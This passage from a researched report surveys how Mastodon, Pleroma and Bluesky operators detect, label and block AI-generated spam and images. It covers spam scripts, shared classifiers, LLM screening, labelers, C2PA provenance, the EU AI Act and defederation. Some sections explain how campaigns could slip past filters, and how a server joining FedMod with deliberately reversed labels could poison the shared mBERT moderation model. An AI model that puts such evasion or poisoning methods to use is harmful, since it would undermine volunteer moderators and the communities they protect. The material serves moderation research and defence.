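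2. The script counts the people who have reported the account, giving more weight to chaos.social's own members than to users of other servers.
3. It leaves the account alone if it belongs to a member or if any member follows it.
4. It searches the account's posts for phrases from earlier spam and for repeated text. It ignores the names of the people mentioned, because spammers send one message to many recipients.
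5. It applies a threshold that depends on who complained. If many members did, a few duplicates are enough. If all the reports came from other servers, it requires more evidence.
6. If the account meets the threshold, the script suspends it on chaos.social. Otherwise a moderator decides.

The operators can change the thresholds during a new wave and regularly check what the script has done. They report that it ran for months without a false positive.

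The script suspends an account only when it finds both complaints and matching text, so a group of people cannot get someone suspended just by filing reports together. It does not check whether a model wrote the text. It exempts everyone whom chaos.social members follow, so the worst a mistake can do is cut the server off from someone no member follows. That person may never notice, so the operators might not hear about every mistake.

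The same safeguards let some spam and propaganda through. In the October 2026 spam wave, the messages came from hijacked accounts, some of which probably had followers on many servers. The script would have spared any account that a chaos.social member followed. A campaign that varies its wording and avoids known phrases would also get past step 4, and propaganda that nobody reports would not reach step 2.

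Operators of other servers are trying out tools that use more signals. FediForum's *Stefan’s Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026) records a demonstration of one that Stefan Hayden, who runs a Mastodon server, had been testing with toot.wales. It flags accounts with odd characteristics, each of which operators can switch on or off and make more or less sensitive. They can first do a dry run to see which recent accounts their settings would have flagged. This matters for a Welsh server because Welsh usernames can contain long runs of letters that look like consonants to an English speaker, and a rule against random-looking names would flag them as spam.

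### Five accounts per server

All these methods depend on seeing enough of a campaign to recognise it. Suppose somebody spreads 600 accounts evenly over 120 servers, so that each operator gets five. If the five use different names and join on different days, the operator has little reason to connect them, although 600 similar accounts on one server would be hard to miss.

Operators whose servers receive the posts see a different part of the activity. If each of the 600 accounts sends ten messages a week to people spread evenly over 1,000 servers, each server receives six messages a week, probably from six different accounts. An account is unlikely to be reported twice on the same server, so a script like chaos.social's would have no account to act on.

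Useful evidence is also split among servers. The operator of an account's home server can see its email address and the internet addresses it connects from, but only for accounts on that server. Other operators may receive posts from more of the coordinated accounts, but they don't get this private data. On the AT Protocol, anyone with enough computing power can read the whole network's public posts in one stream. On the fediverse, someone has to combine evidence from different servers, which operators mostly do by warning each other.

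### Sharing models instead of posts

In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022) proposed that servers exchange trained classifiers, so that operators could share what they learn without pooling their data. The team collected 9.9 million posts from 30 Pleroma servers and used Perspective, an automated classifier for abusive language, to label them as toxic or not. These labels stood in for the decisions of the servers' own moderators.

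Simple classifiers built for each server, based on which words a post contained, worked well when trained on 80% of the server's posts, but no volunteer could label that many. With 500 labelled posts the classifiers did poorly, and on average they needed more than 10,000 to become reasonably accurate.

The team's system, ModPair, lets a server use classifiers from other servers. Each server publishes a summary of the words typical of its posts. A server finds the three others with the summaries most similar to its own, downloads their classifiers, which average 3.2 megabytes, and has the three vote on each incoming post. Similarity matters because classifiers perform worse on communities unlike their own. One from a server devoted to sexual content scored 0.95 on that server and averaged 0.69 on others.

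ModPair still needs some servers to do a lot of labelling. Bin Zia and colleagues reduced this work in 2025 with FedMod, which they tested on data from 50 Mastodon servers. Each server labels only 128 posts and uses them to adjust a copy of mBERT, a small multilingual language model. It then finds servers with similar trending hashtags, exchanges model parameters with them and averages the results, a method known as federated learning. The process repeats once a day by default, and the labelled posts never leave the server.

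The table gives both systems' results as macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target posts that are caught. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic posts.

| System and task | Server working alone | Servers sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ModPair (2022): toxic posts | 0.84 | 0.89 |
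| FedMod (2025): harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| FedMod (2025): posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FedMod (2025): posts that need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Sharing helped on every task. ModPair scored higher, but its classifiers learned from vastly more labelled posts, so the scores do not show that it is the better system. The scores for toxic and harmful posts also measure agreement with Perspective, and real moderators disagree with Perspective and with each other. Scores were lowest for content warnings, which authors add to their own posts, and this gives some idea of the effect of such disagreement.

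The bot-detection scores are the most relevant to this section, but they come from accounts that had declared themselves bots. FedMod scored only 0.73 on these accounts and would presumably do worse on bots that hide what they are.

FedMod also relies on the servers agreeing about what is harmful. The researchers tested this by reversing the labels on some servers, so that harmless posts were marked as harmful and vice versa. With a quarter of the servers reversed, the rest lost 8% of their score but still did better than they would have alone. With half reversed, the rest would have done better alone. Honest operators rarely disagree so completely, but the researchers point out that an attacker could join with reversed labels on purpose. The campaigns of 2026 showed that spammers can easily set up extra servers.

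Neither system was built to find the 600 accounts. A shared classifier can recognise a post that resembles one flagged by moderators on another server, but it does not compare accounts across servers, so it cannot show that the 600 were opened in the same week or all link to the same site.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Instead of training a detector, an operator could ask a large language model to assess a post. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Disinformation on Mastodon*, Khaialiev (2025) tried this with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

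The public timeline of mastodon.social receives at least 1,000 posts an hour. At the thesis's prices, checking that many would have cost roughly $8 to $12 a day with Llama and $480 to $720 with Claude. To reduce the cost, Khaialiev first filtered the posts by behaviour, keeping only those that had a hashtag and came from accounts at most 30 days old, with at most 1,000 followers and at most 100 posts. This cut 175,076 posts to 566.

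All four models classified 78% of the 566 posts the same way. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Llama each labelled about 62% of the posts suspicious, while Claude labelled 82% suspicious. Nobody had established which posts were disinformation, so the thesis can measure only how often the models agreed and not how accurate they were.

Even the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Between 83% and 92% of the "suspicious" verdicts cited features such as a new account or a low follower count, but the filter had already selected posts for these features, and the instructions to the models listed the account's details. The instructions also asked for "AI-generated or suspicious posts", which combines two questions that a moderator needs to keep separate. A newcomer who used a model to write a harmless greeting could fit that description.

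Khaialiev also tested whether rewording the instructions changed the verdicts, using four versions of the instructions on 30 posts. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 10% of the posts, and Llama on 67%. Llama was the only one of the four models that an operator could have run on her own hardware. All four are now old, and newer models may be more consistent, but an operator can repeat this test in an afternoon before relying on any model.

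Nobody examined the 174,510 posts the filter excluded, so the search would have missed campaigns that used older accounts or no hashtags. Propagandists can evade the filter by waiting until their accounts are older or by leaving out hashtags.

### What operators would accept

Many operators do not want such tools at all, or want them only on strict terms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who run or moderate servers, mostly on Mastodon, for *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*. Each session lasted about two hours and included mock-ups of possible features and two invented scenarios, one about an AI that deletes a long-standing member's post. Nine of the 20 worked on servers for LGBTQ+ communities, so the results are better evidence of the range of operators' views than of how common each view is.

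Operators objected most consistently to letting a program make the final decision. Several said that a program cannot be held responsible and that members cannot argue with it. Some had seen automated moderation on commercial networks remove posts by queer people for using words their community has reclaimed. They expected a general-purpose model to make the same mistake on their servers, where what counts as an insult depends on who is speaking to whom.

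They were also worried about where the posts would go. Many wanted any model to run on the server itself, and one said of sending private data to an outside service: "You can immediately close your instance if anyone knows about this." This would rule out the most accurate detectors for some servers, because Pangram's and GPTZero's commercial versions run on the companies' computers. Alternatives that run locally do exist. Visokay and colleagues used a free version of Pangram, and Trokhymovych and colleagues have released a detector based on mBERT, the same small model that FedMod uses. (They warn against using it to ban accounts automatically.)

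Most of the operators' conditions concern who stays in control. A person should decide, and the program should record its reasons and be limited to actions a moderator can undo. It should follow the server's own rules, with settings the operator can change or switch off. Several operators would start with a tool that only flags posts and give it more freedom once it had a good record. They also wanted members to be told in advance, and some wanted a vote, individual consent or time for people to move to another server.

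Several operators would make an exception to human review for images of child sexual abuse, letting a program remove them at once, partly to spare moderators from seeing them. One already had such a system on a Lemmy server. Some would also let a program delete obvious spam accounts when several warning signs coincided. The chaos.social script fits the spam exception fairly well, although it would not satisfy the operator who thought a human should review even the most obvious cases.

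Opinions also differed on whether servers should share information. One operator thought the fediverse couldn't be moderated effectively without AI and imagined AI assistants on different servers querying each other about suspicious users. Others feared that sharing verdicts would give the largest servers more influence. Some preferred to share only fingerprints of spam messages or lists of keywords. Fingerprints might link a campaign's scattered accounts if they post the same text, but would fail if a model reworded each message.

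Training also raised a problem of consent. Most operators considered private messages and posts that users had deleted off limits. Some thought public posts were fair to use because anyone can already copy them. Another operator objected that people on other servers had never agreed to let their posts train this server's model. This objection would also apply to ModPair, because its classifiers learned from posts from other servers as well as each server's own.

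## Labelling generated content

An operator who knows that a model produced a post does not have to remove it. She can leave it up with a label and let readers decide what to make of it. That suits communities that mind hidden use of AI more than the use itself. Four parties can supply a label:

| Who labels | How | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Bot flag, hashtag, content warning or note in the profile | Everyone who receives the post | Spammers leave it out |
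| The generating tool | Hidden watermark or signed provenance data | Anyone with suitable software, if the mark survives | Some tools add no mark, and copying can destroy one |
| The server's moderators | A warning on their own copy, or a rule that members must label | For a warning, only that server's readers | Somebody has to notice the post and judge it |
| An independent labeler | A signed label on the AT Protocol | People whose app applies that labeler's labels | The same, but for a whole network |

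Only the author knows whether a model corrected her commas or wrote the whole post. She can disclose this in a hashtag or content warning, which is part of the post and so reaches every server the post does. Mastodon's bot flag is less useful because it describes how an account publishes, not who or what wrote its posts.

On Bluesky, authors can embed a "self-label" in their own posts, but they have to choose from a fixed set of values. The values listed in Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* do not include AI. SocialBee, which sells social media management software, reported in October 2026 that Bluesky was working on an automation label for profiles. Like Mastodon's flag, it would mark automated accounts, not generated posts.

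Disclosure may also attract unwelcome attention. According to the blog astral100, Bluesky's moderators suspended a clearly labelled bot called Amebo on its first day of answering questions at a 2026 conference. They gave no explanation and did not answer its creator's appeal, though they eventually restored the account. This single case is not enough to establish that the label caused the suspension.

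### How a labeler works

Bluesky separates labelling from hosting partly because people who understand a community may not have the skills to run a server. A labeler for AI images would work like this:

1. Its makers set up an account and publish a list of the labels they use. As AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler* explains, each entry has a name, a description and a default setting.
2. One of its moderators decides that a model generated Ana's picture. The labeler creates a small record containing its own identifier, the address of Ana's post, a short word such as "ai-imagery" and the time.
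3. The labeler signs the record with a private key. Other services can check the signature against a public key in the labeler's identity document, so nobody else can issue labels in its name.
4. Ben opens the labeler's profile and presses a subscribe button, which Turner, in *How to use Bluesky Labellers*, describes as hard to miss.
5. Ben's app now names this labeler whenever it requests posts, and the App View, the service that supplies posts to the app, includes the labeler's labels in its reply.
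6. The app applies the setting Ben has chosen. "Hide" keeps the picture out of his feeds. "Warn" covers it or adds a notice, depending on how the labeler defined the label. "Off" ignores the label.

Labelers can disagree, and the protocol has no procedure for settling their disputes. AT Protocol's *Labels* lets a labeler retract a label by publishing a "negation", but only for its own labels. A negation does not assert the opposite of the label, so retracting "spam" does not certify that a post is not spam. If a second labeler concludes that Ana painted her picture, it can publish a "human-made" label, but it cannot remove the first labeler's label.

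An app has to decide how to handle labels from more than one labeler. In the sample code in AT Protocol's *Add Labels to Your App*, a single "hide" label is enough to hide an item. An app that treats AI labels this way will hide more human work with each labeler the user adds. If two labelers each wrongly mark 1% of human pictures, and make different mistakes, the app will hide 2% of them.

Labelers also have no good way to express doubt. The specification strongly advises against putting scores or confidence levels in a label, so a picture that a moderator thought was probably generated gets the same label as one whose author admitted it was generated.

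Open disagreement between labelers may be rare simply because they seldom examine the same posts. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 3,160,851 labelled posts, accounts and other items, only 3.2% of which had labels from more than one service. Different labelers had applied the same label to just nine items. They often used different words for similar things, which makes their judgements harder to compare.

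### A volunteer labeler for AI images

*Bluesky labels* describes the AI Imagery Labeler, which the artist Davis built for people who want to avoid AI images. Its guidelines define AI-generated images as any visual content that AI created or modified. That would include a photograph edited with an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The guidelines also attribute AI-generated images to generative adversarial networks, an older technique that most popular image generators no longer use.

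Moderators have some training in what to look for and judge the pictures themselves, for now without detection software. They stay anonymous to users, which protects them from harassment but means that an artist who disputes a decision knows the moderator only by a label such as "Moderator 2". The guidelines don't include figures for the share of AI images the team finds or how often it is wrong. A subscriber therefore cannot tell whether anyone checked an unlabelled picture.

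The second is much more likely. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found that Bluesky's own moderation service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, or about 50,000 a day. A volunteer working two hours a day could check 720 pictures at ten seconds each. Money for such work is also short. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* program, which offered small grants to independent labelers, has been closed to new applications since 2025. Labeling generated text would be even harder, since detectors do poorly on short posts and human readers have few clues.

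### Following a picture from the generator to another server

The tool that generates content can also label it, so nobody has to recognise it as AI-generated later. For example, a commercial image generator that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, also marketed as Content Credentials) attaches a manifest to each picture. The manifest is a signed set of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved.

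According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), software that checks a manifest can detect tampering with the manifest and with some parts of the file, but the standard was not designed to determine whether the content is authentic. A manifest can also omit edits that nobody recorded. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has no manifest.

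Ana's manifest can disappear at several points on the way to Ben:

- **Before upload.** If Ana posts a screenshot, the new file has no manifest.
- **On her server.** Software that recompresses the picture or strips its metadata can discard the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most upload paths do so.
- **During resizing.** The signature covers the original pixels, so it no longer matches a smaller version. ModPageSpeed's *Keep C2PA content credentials through image optimization* concludes that no resizing method can keep the original signed manifest valid.
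- **In a delivery network.** Some operators pay another company to deliver their images. Fastly's *AI content provenance C2PA support with Image Optimizer* describes a service that strips metadata by default but can preserve the manifest if the customer asks for it. Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* describes a similar option, which the account holder has to enable.
- **On Ben's server.** If it makes its own copy or thumbnail, the picture goes through the same risks again, under settings that Ana's operator does not control.

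Whether a manifest survives depends on the software on the sending and receiving servers, including its version and settings. There seems to be no published comparison of how Mastodon, Pleroma, Lemmy and PeerTube handle manifests. An operator can test her own server by uploading a signed picture, downloading it from there and from another server, and running both copies through a free C2PA checker. She would have to repeat the test after an upgrade.

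A watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels, survives more of these changes. It holds less information than a manifest, but it can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends using both. The receiving server still needs software that can read that particular watermark, and its operator has to decide what to show readers when the software finds one.

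Large companies have not solved these problems either. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labels* reported multiple gaps in labelling after an audit of three generators and five social media platforms.

### What a missing mark tells a moderator

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures on a server are generated, and 30 of those arrive with a readable mark. Of the 970 pictures without one, 70 are generated. Finding no readable mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is generated only slightly, from 10% to 7.2%.

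If *p* is the share of pictures that are generated, *c* is the share of generated pictures with a readable mark, and no human picture has a mark, then the chance that an unmarked picture is generated is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). If *c* were 90%, the chance would fall to about 1%, and a missing mark would be quite good evidence that a picture was not generated.

But *c* is an average over everyone who posts generated pictures, and the people a moderator most wants to catch do the most to avoid marks. They can take a screenshot, or run an open-weight model on their own computer with software that never adds a mark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) names local use of open-source tools as a case where provenance schemes fail. For these people *c* is close to zero, so a moderator can learn nothing from a missing mark. Marks are therefore more useful for identifying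 generated pictures from people who have no reason to hide them than for clearing anyone of suspicion.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some marking and labelling since 2 August 2026. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the end of this grace period. The duties fall on "providers", who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and "deployers", who use them. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts.

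| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that offers an image or text generator | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
| Company that offers a chatbot, social media bot or AI agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |
| Business that publishes a deepfake | Disclose it visibly |
| Publisher of generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility |
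| Private individual who shares a deepfake on social media | None |
| Developer who releases only a model, not a complete AI system | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
| Server that only carries other people's posts | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks |

A volunteer server is therefore not covered as a host, whatever its members post. Other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, may still impose duties on it. The operator can also take on duties by using AI herself. The exemption for personal use covers only individuals, so an association that runs a server would have to disclose a deepfake it published itself. An operator who built a chatbot for her members might count as its provider, even if it was free.

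The rules on agents resemble toot.wales's requirement that AI agents name a human owner. The Commission wants developers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An operator could model her own rule on this.

The marking duty does not apply to somebody who publishes only an open-weight model, but it does apply to somebody who turns one into a complete image generator and offers it in the EU, even if the software is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine may influence a company with a product to sell, but it does little to deter an anonymous spammer.

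### Which uses people accept

A label such as "AI" covers everything from a corrected comma to an invented photograph, and users of these networks judge those very differently. Between June and August 2026, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 people: four who used only Mastodon, eight who used only Bluesky and eight who used both. The researchers asked them about seven uses of generative AI:

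- writing a post from bullet points
- making a picture to go with a post
- shortening a post
- correcting its grammar and spelling
- summarising a feed
- choosing posts for a feed
- helping people work out what they want in a feed

Several participants were more comfortable with shortening and correcting than with generating, because the author's message would probably stay the same. One called image generation the "most transformative" use. Some also objected to image generation because developers had trained the models on artists' work without permission, or because of the energy it uses. Two uses outside the seven, translation and describing images for people who cannot see them, appealed to several participants because they let more people take part.

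Whether a tool was acceptable could depend on the post. One participant was happy for a model to shorten an announcement, but not something in which a person had "poured out [their] heart". Another thought expanding bullet points might give a voice to people who were afraid to post, but wondered whether it would still be their voice. A third saw little point in summarising friends' posts, since people are there to read them, but would accept summaries that help moderators sort reports.

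Some participants, like the operators Zhang and colleagues interviewed, preferred a locally run model to a large company's service. This complicates the case against open-weight models. They let spammers generate content without marks, but they also let a community use a model without sending its members' data to a company.

One person suggested disclosing AI use with a line in the profile or image description. Another wanted people to explain how they had used AI, which only the author can do reliably. A labeler could approximate this with separate labels for translated text and generated images, but its moderators would often have to guess.

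The interviews cannot show how common any of these views is, and Mahinpei and colleagues do not use them to do so. Participants were volunteers reacting to imagined features, and some changed their minds as they talked. One started from the position "AI bad!" and came to see some uses for it. Reactions to a real product were harsher. Bluesky's developers released Attie, a tool that uses a language model to build custom feeds, and its account soon became the second most blocked on the network.

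### Rules on individual servers

Servers differ in what they forbid and in what moderators must establish to enforce the rules. datasci.social admits only human users and mastodon.social refuses generative-AI accounts, so their moderators have to judge who or what is operating an account. toot.wales has a disclosure rule for accounts, under which it accepts agents whose owners identify themselves and pay.

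On 25 September 2026, Stefano Marinelli, who operates the Mastodon server BSD Cafe, asked members not to promote or advertise AI services there, or to promote the idea that replacing human work with AI is desirable or inevitable. Members may still discuss AI. Marinelli objected mainly to the concentration of the technology in a few very large companies and to its use to scale up spam and abuse.

A moderator can enforce the BSD Cafe rule by reading the post, because the rule applies regardless of who or what wrote it. Even a hand-typed advertisement for a chatbot would break it. However, the rule alone would not stop a member from posting a generated landscape without comment, so it offers little to members who do not want to see generated pictures.

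The big commercial platforms rely more on disclosure of individual posts. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) found that YouTube and TikTok required creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material. A volunteer server could adopt the same rule, but when a member has not disclosed anything, its moderators would still have to prove that a model was involved. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports another approach, in which platforms apply their existing rules to AI-generated content. This requires the least work from moderators but gives readers no information about a post's origin.

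A "human-only" server needs to define the term, because it could ban automated members and still want automated help. Matias (2026) points out that automation can spare moderators from looking at very disturbing material. He also recalls that some Black online communities asked applicants for photographs of their skin, or had them apply to join as allies, and that reviewing the applications took a lot of time and energy.

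### What labels do to readers

AI labels mostly make readers trust the labelled material less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

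An AI label identifies a post's origin, so it would lower trust in a generated translation of a correct flood warning as well as in an invented news report. Lower trust is useful if the post is false, but an operator worried about false claims would do better to label the claim itself.

Labelling some items can also change how people judge the rest. In studies of warnings on disputed content, people found unlabelled items more credible when other items had warnings, even after researchers explained how the labelling worked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this "implied truth effect". If AI labels work the same way, a labeler that finds only a small share of generated pictures could make readers more confident in the ones it missed. On a server where 70 of 970 unlabelled pictures are generated, that confidence would be misplaced for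 those 70.

The same work describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when the researchers attributed it to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A social media timeline is such a mixture, so authors who disclose AI use lose trust, while those who don't disclose it avoid this penalty and may even benefit from the labels on other people's posts.

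### When the label is wrong

A human artist whose work is mistakenly labelled as AI-generated suffers the same penalty. In another experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were presented as AI-generated. The AI Imagery Labeler stresses that its label implies no judgement, but people evidently judge work more harshly when it carries an AI label.

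Labelling mistakes happen even with automated provenance signals. Creative Bloq reported that Instagram's "Made with AI" label was appearing on pictures with very minor Photoshop edits. If the editing tool used AI, such a label can be technically defensible but still mislead people about who made the picture.

Willison (2024) quotes an artist with decades of practice who was upset at being accused of using AI after people spread a "detection site" verdict as fact. The artist asked people to look at a portfolio before accusing anyone. A moderator or labeler can do that in a few minutes, and can write to the artist before labelling anything. Neither check is conclusive, since a portfolio can be generated too, but the effort is small compared with the harm of a wrong label.

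Correcting a mistaken label is technically simple on the AT Protocol. The labeler publishes a negation, and services should then stop showing the label. People who have repeated the accusation in their own posts have to delete those posts themselves.

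## Restricting accounts and cutting off servers

Labels don't remove posts, so they are little help when server A is sending the members of server B hundreds of machine-written advertisements a day. B's operator can restrict what her server accepts from A, but each restriction also takes something away from her own members, sometimes permanently.

### From a filter to a full block

The table runs from the mildest measure to the harshest. Apart from the row on filters, it follows Mastodon's documentation.

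| What B does | What people on B lose | What people on A lose | Can B reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters posts by keyword or another rule | Matching posts, including harmless ones | Readers for those posts | Yes, for later posts |
| Limits A | Chance encounters with accounts they do not follow | New readers on B; their new follows need approval | Yes |
| Rejects media from A | Pictures, other attachments, profile images and custom emoji | Everything in their posts except the text | Yes, for later posts |
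| Suspends one account on A | That account's posts and profile | Only the suspended person loses anything: all contacts on B | Partly; the person's follows do not come back |
| Defederates from A | All posts from A, and every follow in either direction | The same | Partly; contact can resume, but the follows do not come back |

If B limits A, little changes for Ben, who already follows Ana, and other people on B can still find her by searching. If she mentions someone who doesn't follow her, B sets the notification aside by default. Limiting therefore works quite well against spammers who mention strangers, without breaking existing connections.

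Even a brief defederation removes follows between the two servers, and Mastodon does not restore them when the block is lifted. If B blocks A on a Friday, during a spam wave, and lifts the block on Monday, Ben and Ana have to notice that they no longer follow each other and follow each other again. Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon* adds that a block on a domain covers its subdomains. This stops a spammer from evading the block by moving to a new subdomain, but it also cuts off unrelated servers that share the domain.

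When server B suspends an account on server A or defederates from A, people on A can still read B's posts unless B's operator changes the default setting. A spammer who studies B to write a convincing application to join it can therefore keep doing so after B blocks him.

The person affected may not find out either. Mastodon emails members about decisions against their accounts and gives them 20 days to appeal. But only A has Ana's email address, so she gets no email when B suspends her.

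### Rules that act on each message

Pleroma, the other common program for short posts, lets an operator set rules, known as policies, that her server applies to incoming messages automatically. A policy can let a message through, alter it or reject it. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, recorded which policies 1,298 Pleroma servers used between 16 December 2020 and 24 April 2021. They found 46, of which 26 came with the software and operators had written the other 20. These are the ones that bear most on spam and unwanted posts:

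| Policy | What it does | Servers using it |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectAge | Rejects old posts or keeps them out of public feeds; the default limit is seven days | 869 |
| Tag | Applies a measure, such as a "sensitive" mark, to individual accounts the operator has tagged | 429 |
| Simple | Applies a measure, from removing media to rejecting everything, to whole servers | 330 |
| Hellthread | Rejects or hides posts that mention more than a set number of people | 87 |
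| Keyword | Rejects, hides or rewrites posts that match a pattern | 42 |
| AntiLinkSpam | Rejects posts with links from new users | 32 |
| ForceBotUnlisted | Keeps bots' posts out of public feeds | 23 |

ObjectAge was the most common policy because new installations enabled it by default, and it applies regardless of whether a post is harmful. Few operators had turned on the anti-spam policies. AntiLinkSpam, for example, was active on only 2.5% of the servers.

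Some of these rules work fairly well against the spam of 2026 because they ignore wording, which a language model can vary. In October, hijacked accounts sent messages that each addressed 30 to 40 people. A Hellthread limit of 20 would have stopped all of them without anyone reading them. The sender could get under the limit by writing to five people at a time, but would then have to send up to eight times as many messages, which might trigger other defences. AntiLinkSpam would probably have caught mrfr's graphene advertisement, but it would also catch a newcomer who introduces herself with a link to her website.

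### Which servers operators reject

Most operators in the 2021 data did not sanction other servers. The Simple policy lets operators impose sanctions, and 330 servers had it enabled. About 240 of these (73%), or fewer than one in five of all servers in the data, used it to reject at least one other server completely. Rejection, the harshest measure, made up 62.8% of all actions taken under the policy.

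Hassan and colleagues also report that 86.2% of Pleroma users were on servers that at least one other server had rejected. A single rejection by one small server was enough to count, and large servers receive more rejections. Of the 1,200 rejected servers in the study, including those running other software, 86.8% had been rejected by fewer than ten others, so nearly all their members could still reach most of the network.

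Researchers manually reviewed 92 rejected servers to find out why operators had rejected them. Of those they could classify, 90.6% carried mainly hateful, sexual or profane material. The categories did not include spam.

Operators today give a wider range of reasons for blocking servers. The Mastodon server flipping.rocks blocks consistent sources of spam and illegal content, servers that permit harassment or bigotry, and servers that interact with many such servers. In interviews for *Trust and Friction* (2025), operators often treated open registration as a warning sign, since it can let in bots that then reach everyone connected to the server. When a server was compromised, they mostly blocked it.

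### The harmless members of a blocked server

Rejecting a server affects everyone on it, not only the users who prompted the rejection. Hassan and colleagues tried to measure this collateral damage on rejected Pleroma servers with more than one user. They used the abuse classifier Perspective to score 59,300 public posts by about 1,620 people and concluded that 95.8% of these people were harmless.

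The figure depends heavily on the definition. A user counted as harmful only if their posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity, profanity or sexual content. Someone who alternated between vicious posts scoring 0.95 and pleasantries scoring 0.15 would average 0.55 and count as harmless. About one post in twelve was harmful, so some of the harmful posts may well have come from "harmless" users. Perspective also scores only text, although many of the rejected servers were known for their images.

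Still, when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5, which would catch the person in that example, 86.4% of users counted as harmless. Most people on the rejected servers had probably done nothing that a moderator would have suspended them for individually.

*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) measured how users behaved after one server blocked another. It studied 214 of these defederations between Mastodon and Pleroma servers in 2021 and 2022, and followed accounts that had replied to someone on the other side, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. It compared each account with a similar one that the block had not affected, over about three months before and after.

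On the blocked servers, a typical account went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a fall of 21%. The matched accounts wrote 22.8 a week after the same date. Posts from the blocked servers did not become measurably less toxic, which is unsurprising if most users there had not been toxic before and nobody had told them why their server was blocked.

The researchers detected no fall in posting on the blocking servers and suggest that defederation may avoid some of the harms of other sanctions. The evidence for that is weak, because with only 150 accounts, their estimate is compatible with anything from a drop of about 22% to a rise of about 7%. People can also keep posting as much as before and still miss friends they have lost contact with. The study left out accounts that went through blocks on more than one day, so it provides little evidence about servers that dozens of operators block within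 a week.

The harm done by defederating from a server that sends spam depends on whether it has legitimate users. If a spammer set up the server, as some did in March 2026, defederation harms no legitimate users. But when bots flood a real community, as happened to poliverso.org in September, a block also cuts off members who were the first to be affected by the spam. Limiting such a server is usually better, because the operator can lift the limit when the spam stops, and every follow will still be in place. If the problem is generated images, rejecting the server's media may be enough. Suspending the accounts individually would be fairest, but at a minute each, 500 accounts would take a volunteer more than eight hours.

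### How long operators take

Anaobi, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Will Admins Cope?*, studied how much of this work administrators could manage, using data from 1,740 Pleroma servers between December 2020 and October 2021. Of the servers that gave information about their administrators, 71.6% had only one. The number of posts grew by 60.3% over the ten months, but the number of administrators grew by only 35.6%, and many of the new ones joined small servers that needed them least. Two thirds of the servers used only the policies enabled by default.

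Operators took an average of 82.3 days from their server's first contact with another server to act against it. This average may overstate reaction time, because the other server may have behaved well at first, but it also excludes operators who never acted. Extra moderators made little difference to the delay, which was 103 days on servers with them and 111 days on servers without them (these two figures were calculated separately from the 82.3-day average). They made a much larger difference to whether anyone acted at all. Of the servers without extra moderators, 70% had taken no action against any other server, compared with 38% of those with them.

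The researchers then built WatchGen, a program that gives operators a list of servers to examine more closely. It learns from past decisions which features of a server, such as its number of posts, mentions per post and use of hate words, tend to precede a sanction. With data pooled from all the servers, it identified 68% of those that somebody had sanctioned, and 88% of its warnings were right, for an F1 score of 0.77. When each server had to learn only from its own data and that of the servers it was connected to, the average F1 score fell to 0.55. Small servers, which most need the help, did worse than large ones.

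WatchGen relies heavily on how much a server posts. Without the two features that measure this, its pooled score dropped from 0.77 to 0.62. It also needed at least five months of data to perform best. A spammer can set up a server, send a hundred thousand messages over a weekend and abandon it before there is any history to learn from.

That is a reason for caution with both Pleroma studies. Their data end in 2021, before mass AI spam, and they mostly concern toxicity on servers that had no reason to hide months of abuse by their members. The findings about overworked volunteers probably still hold, because volunteers do all the moderating on most servers in IFTAS's 2026 survey. But a delay of 82 days, which prolongs people's exposure to an abusive server, gives a spammer enough time to finish.

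### Gab, the first large test

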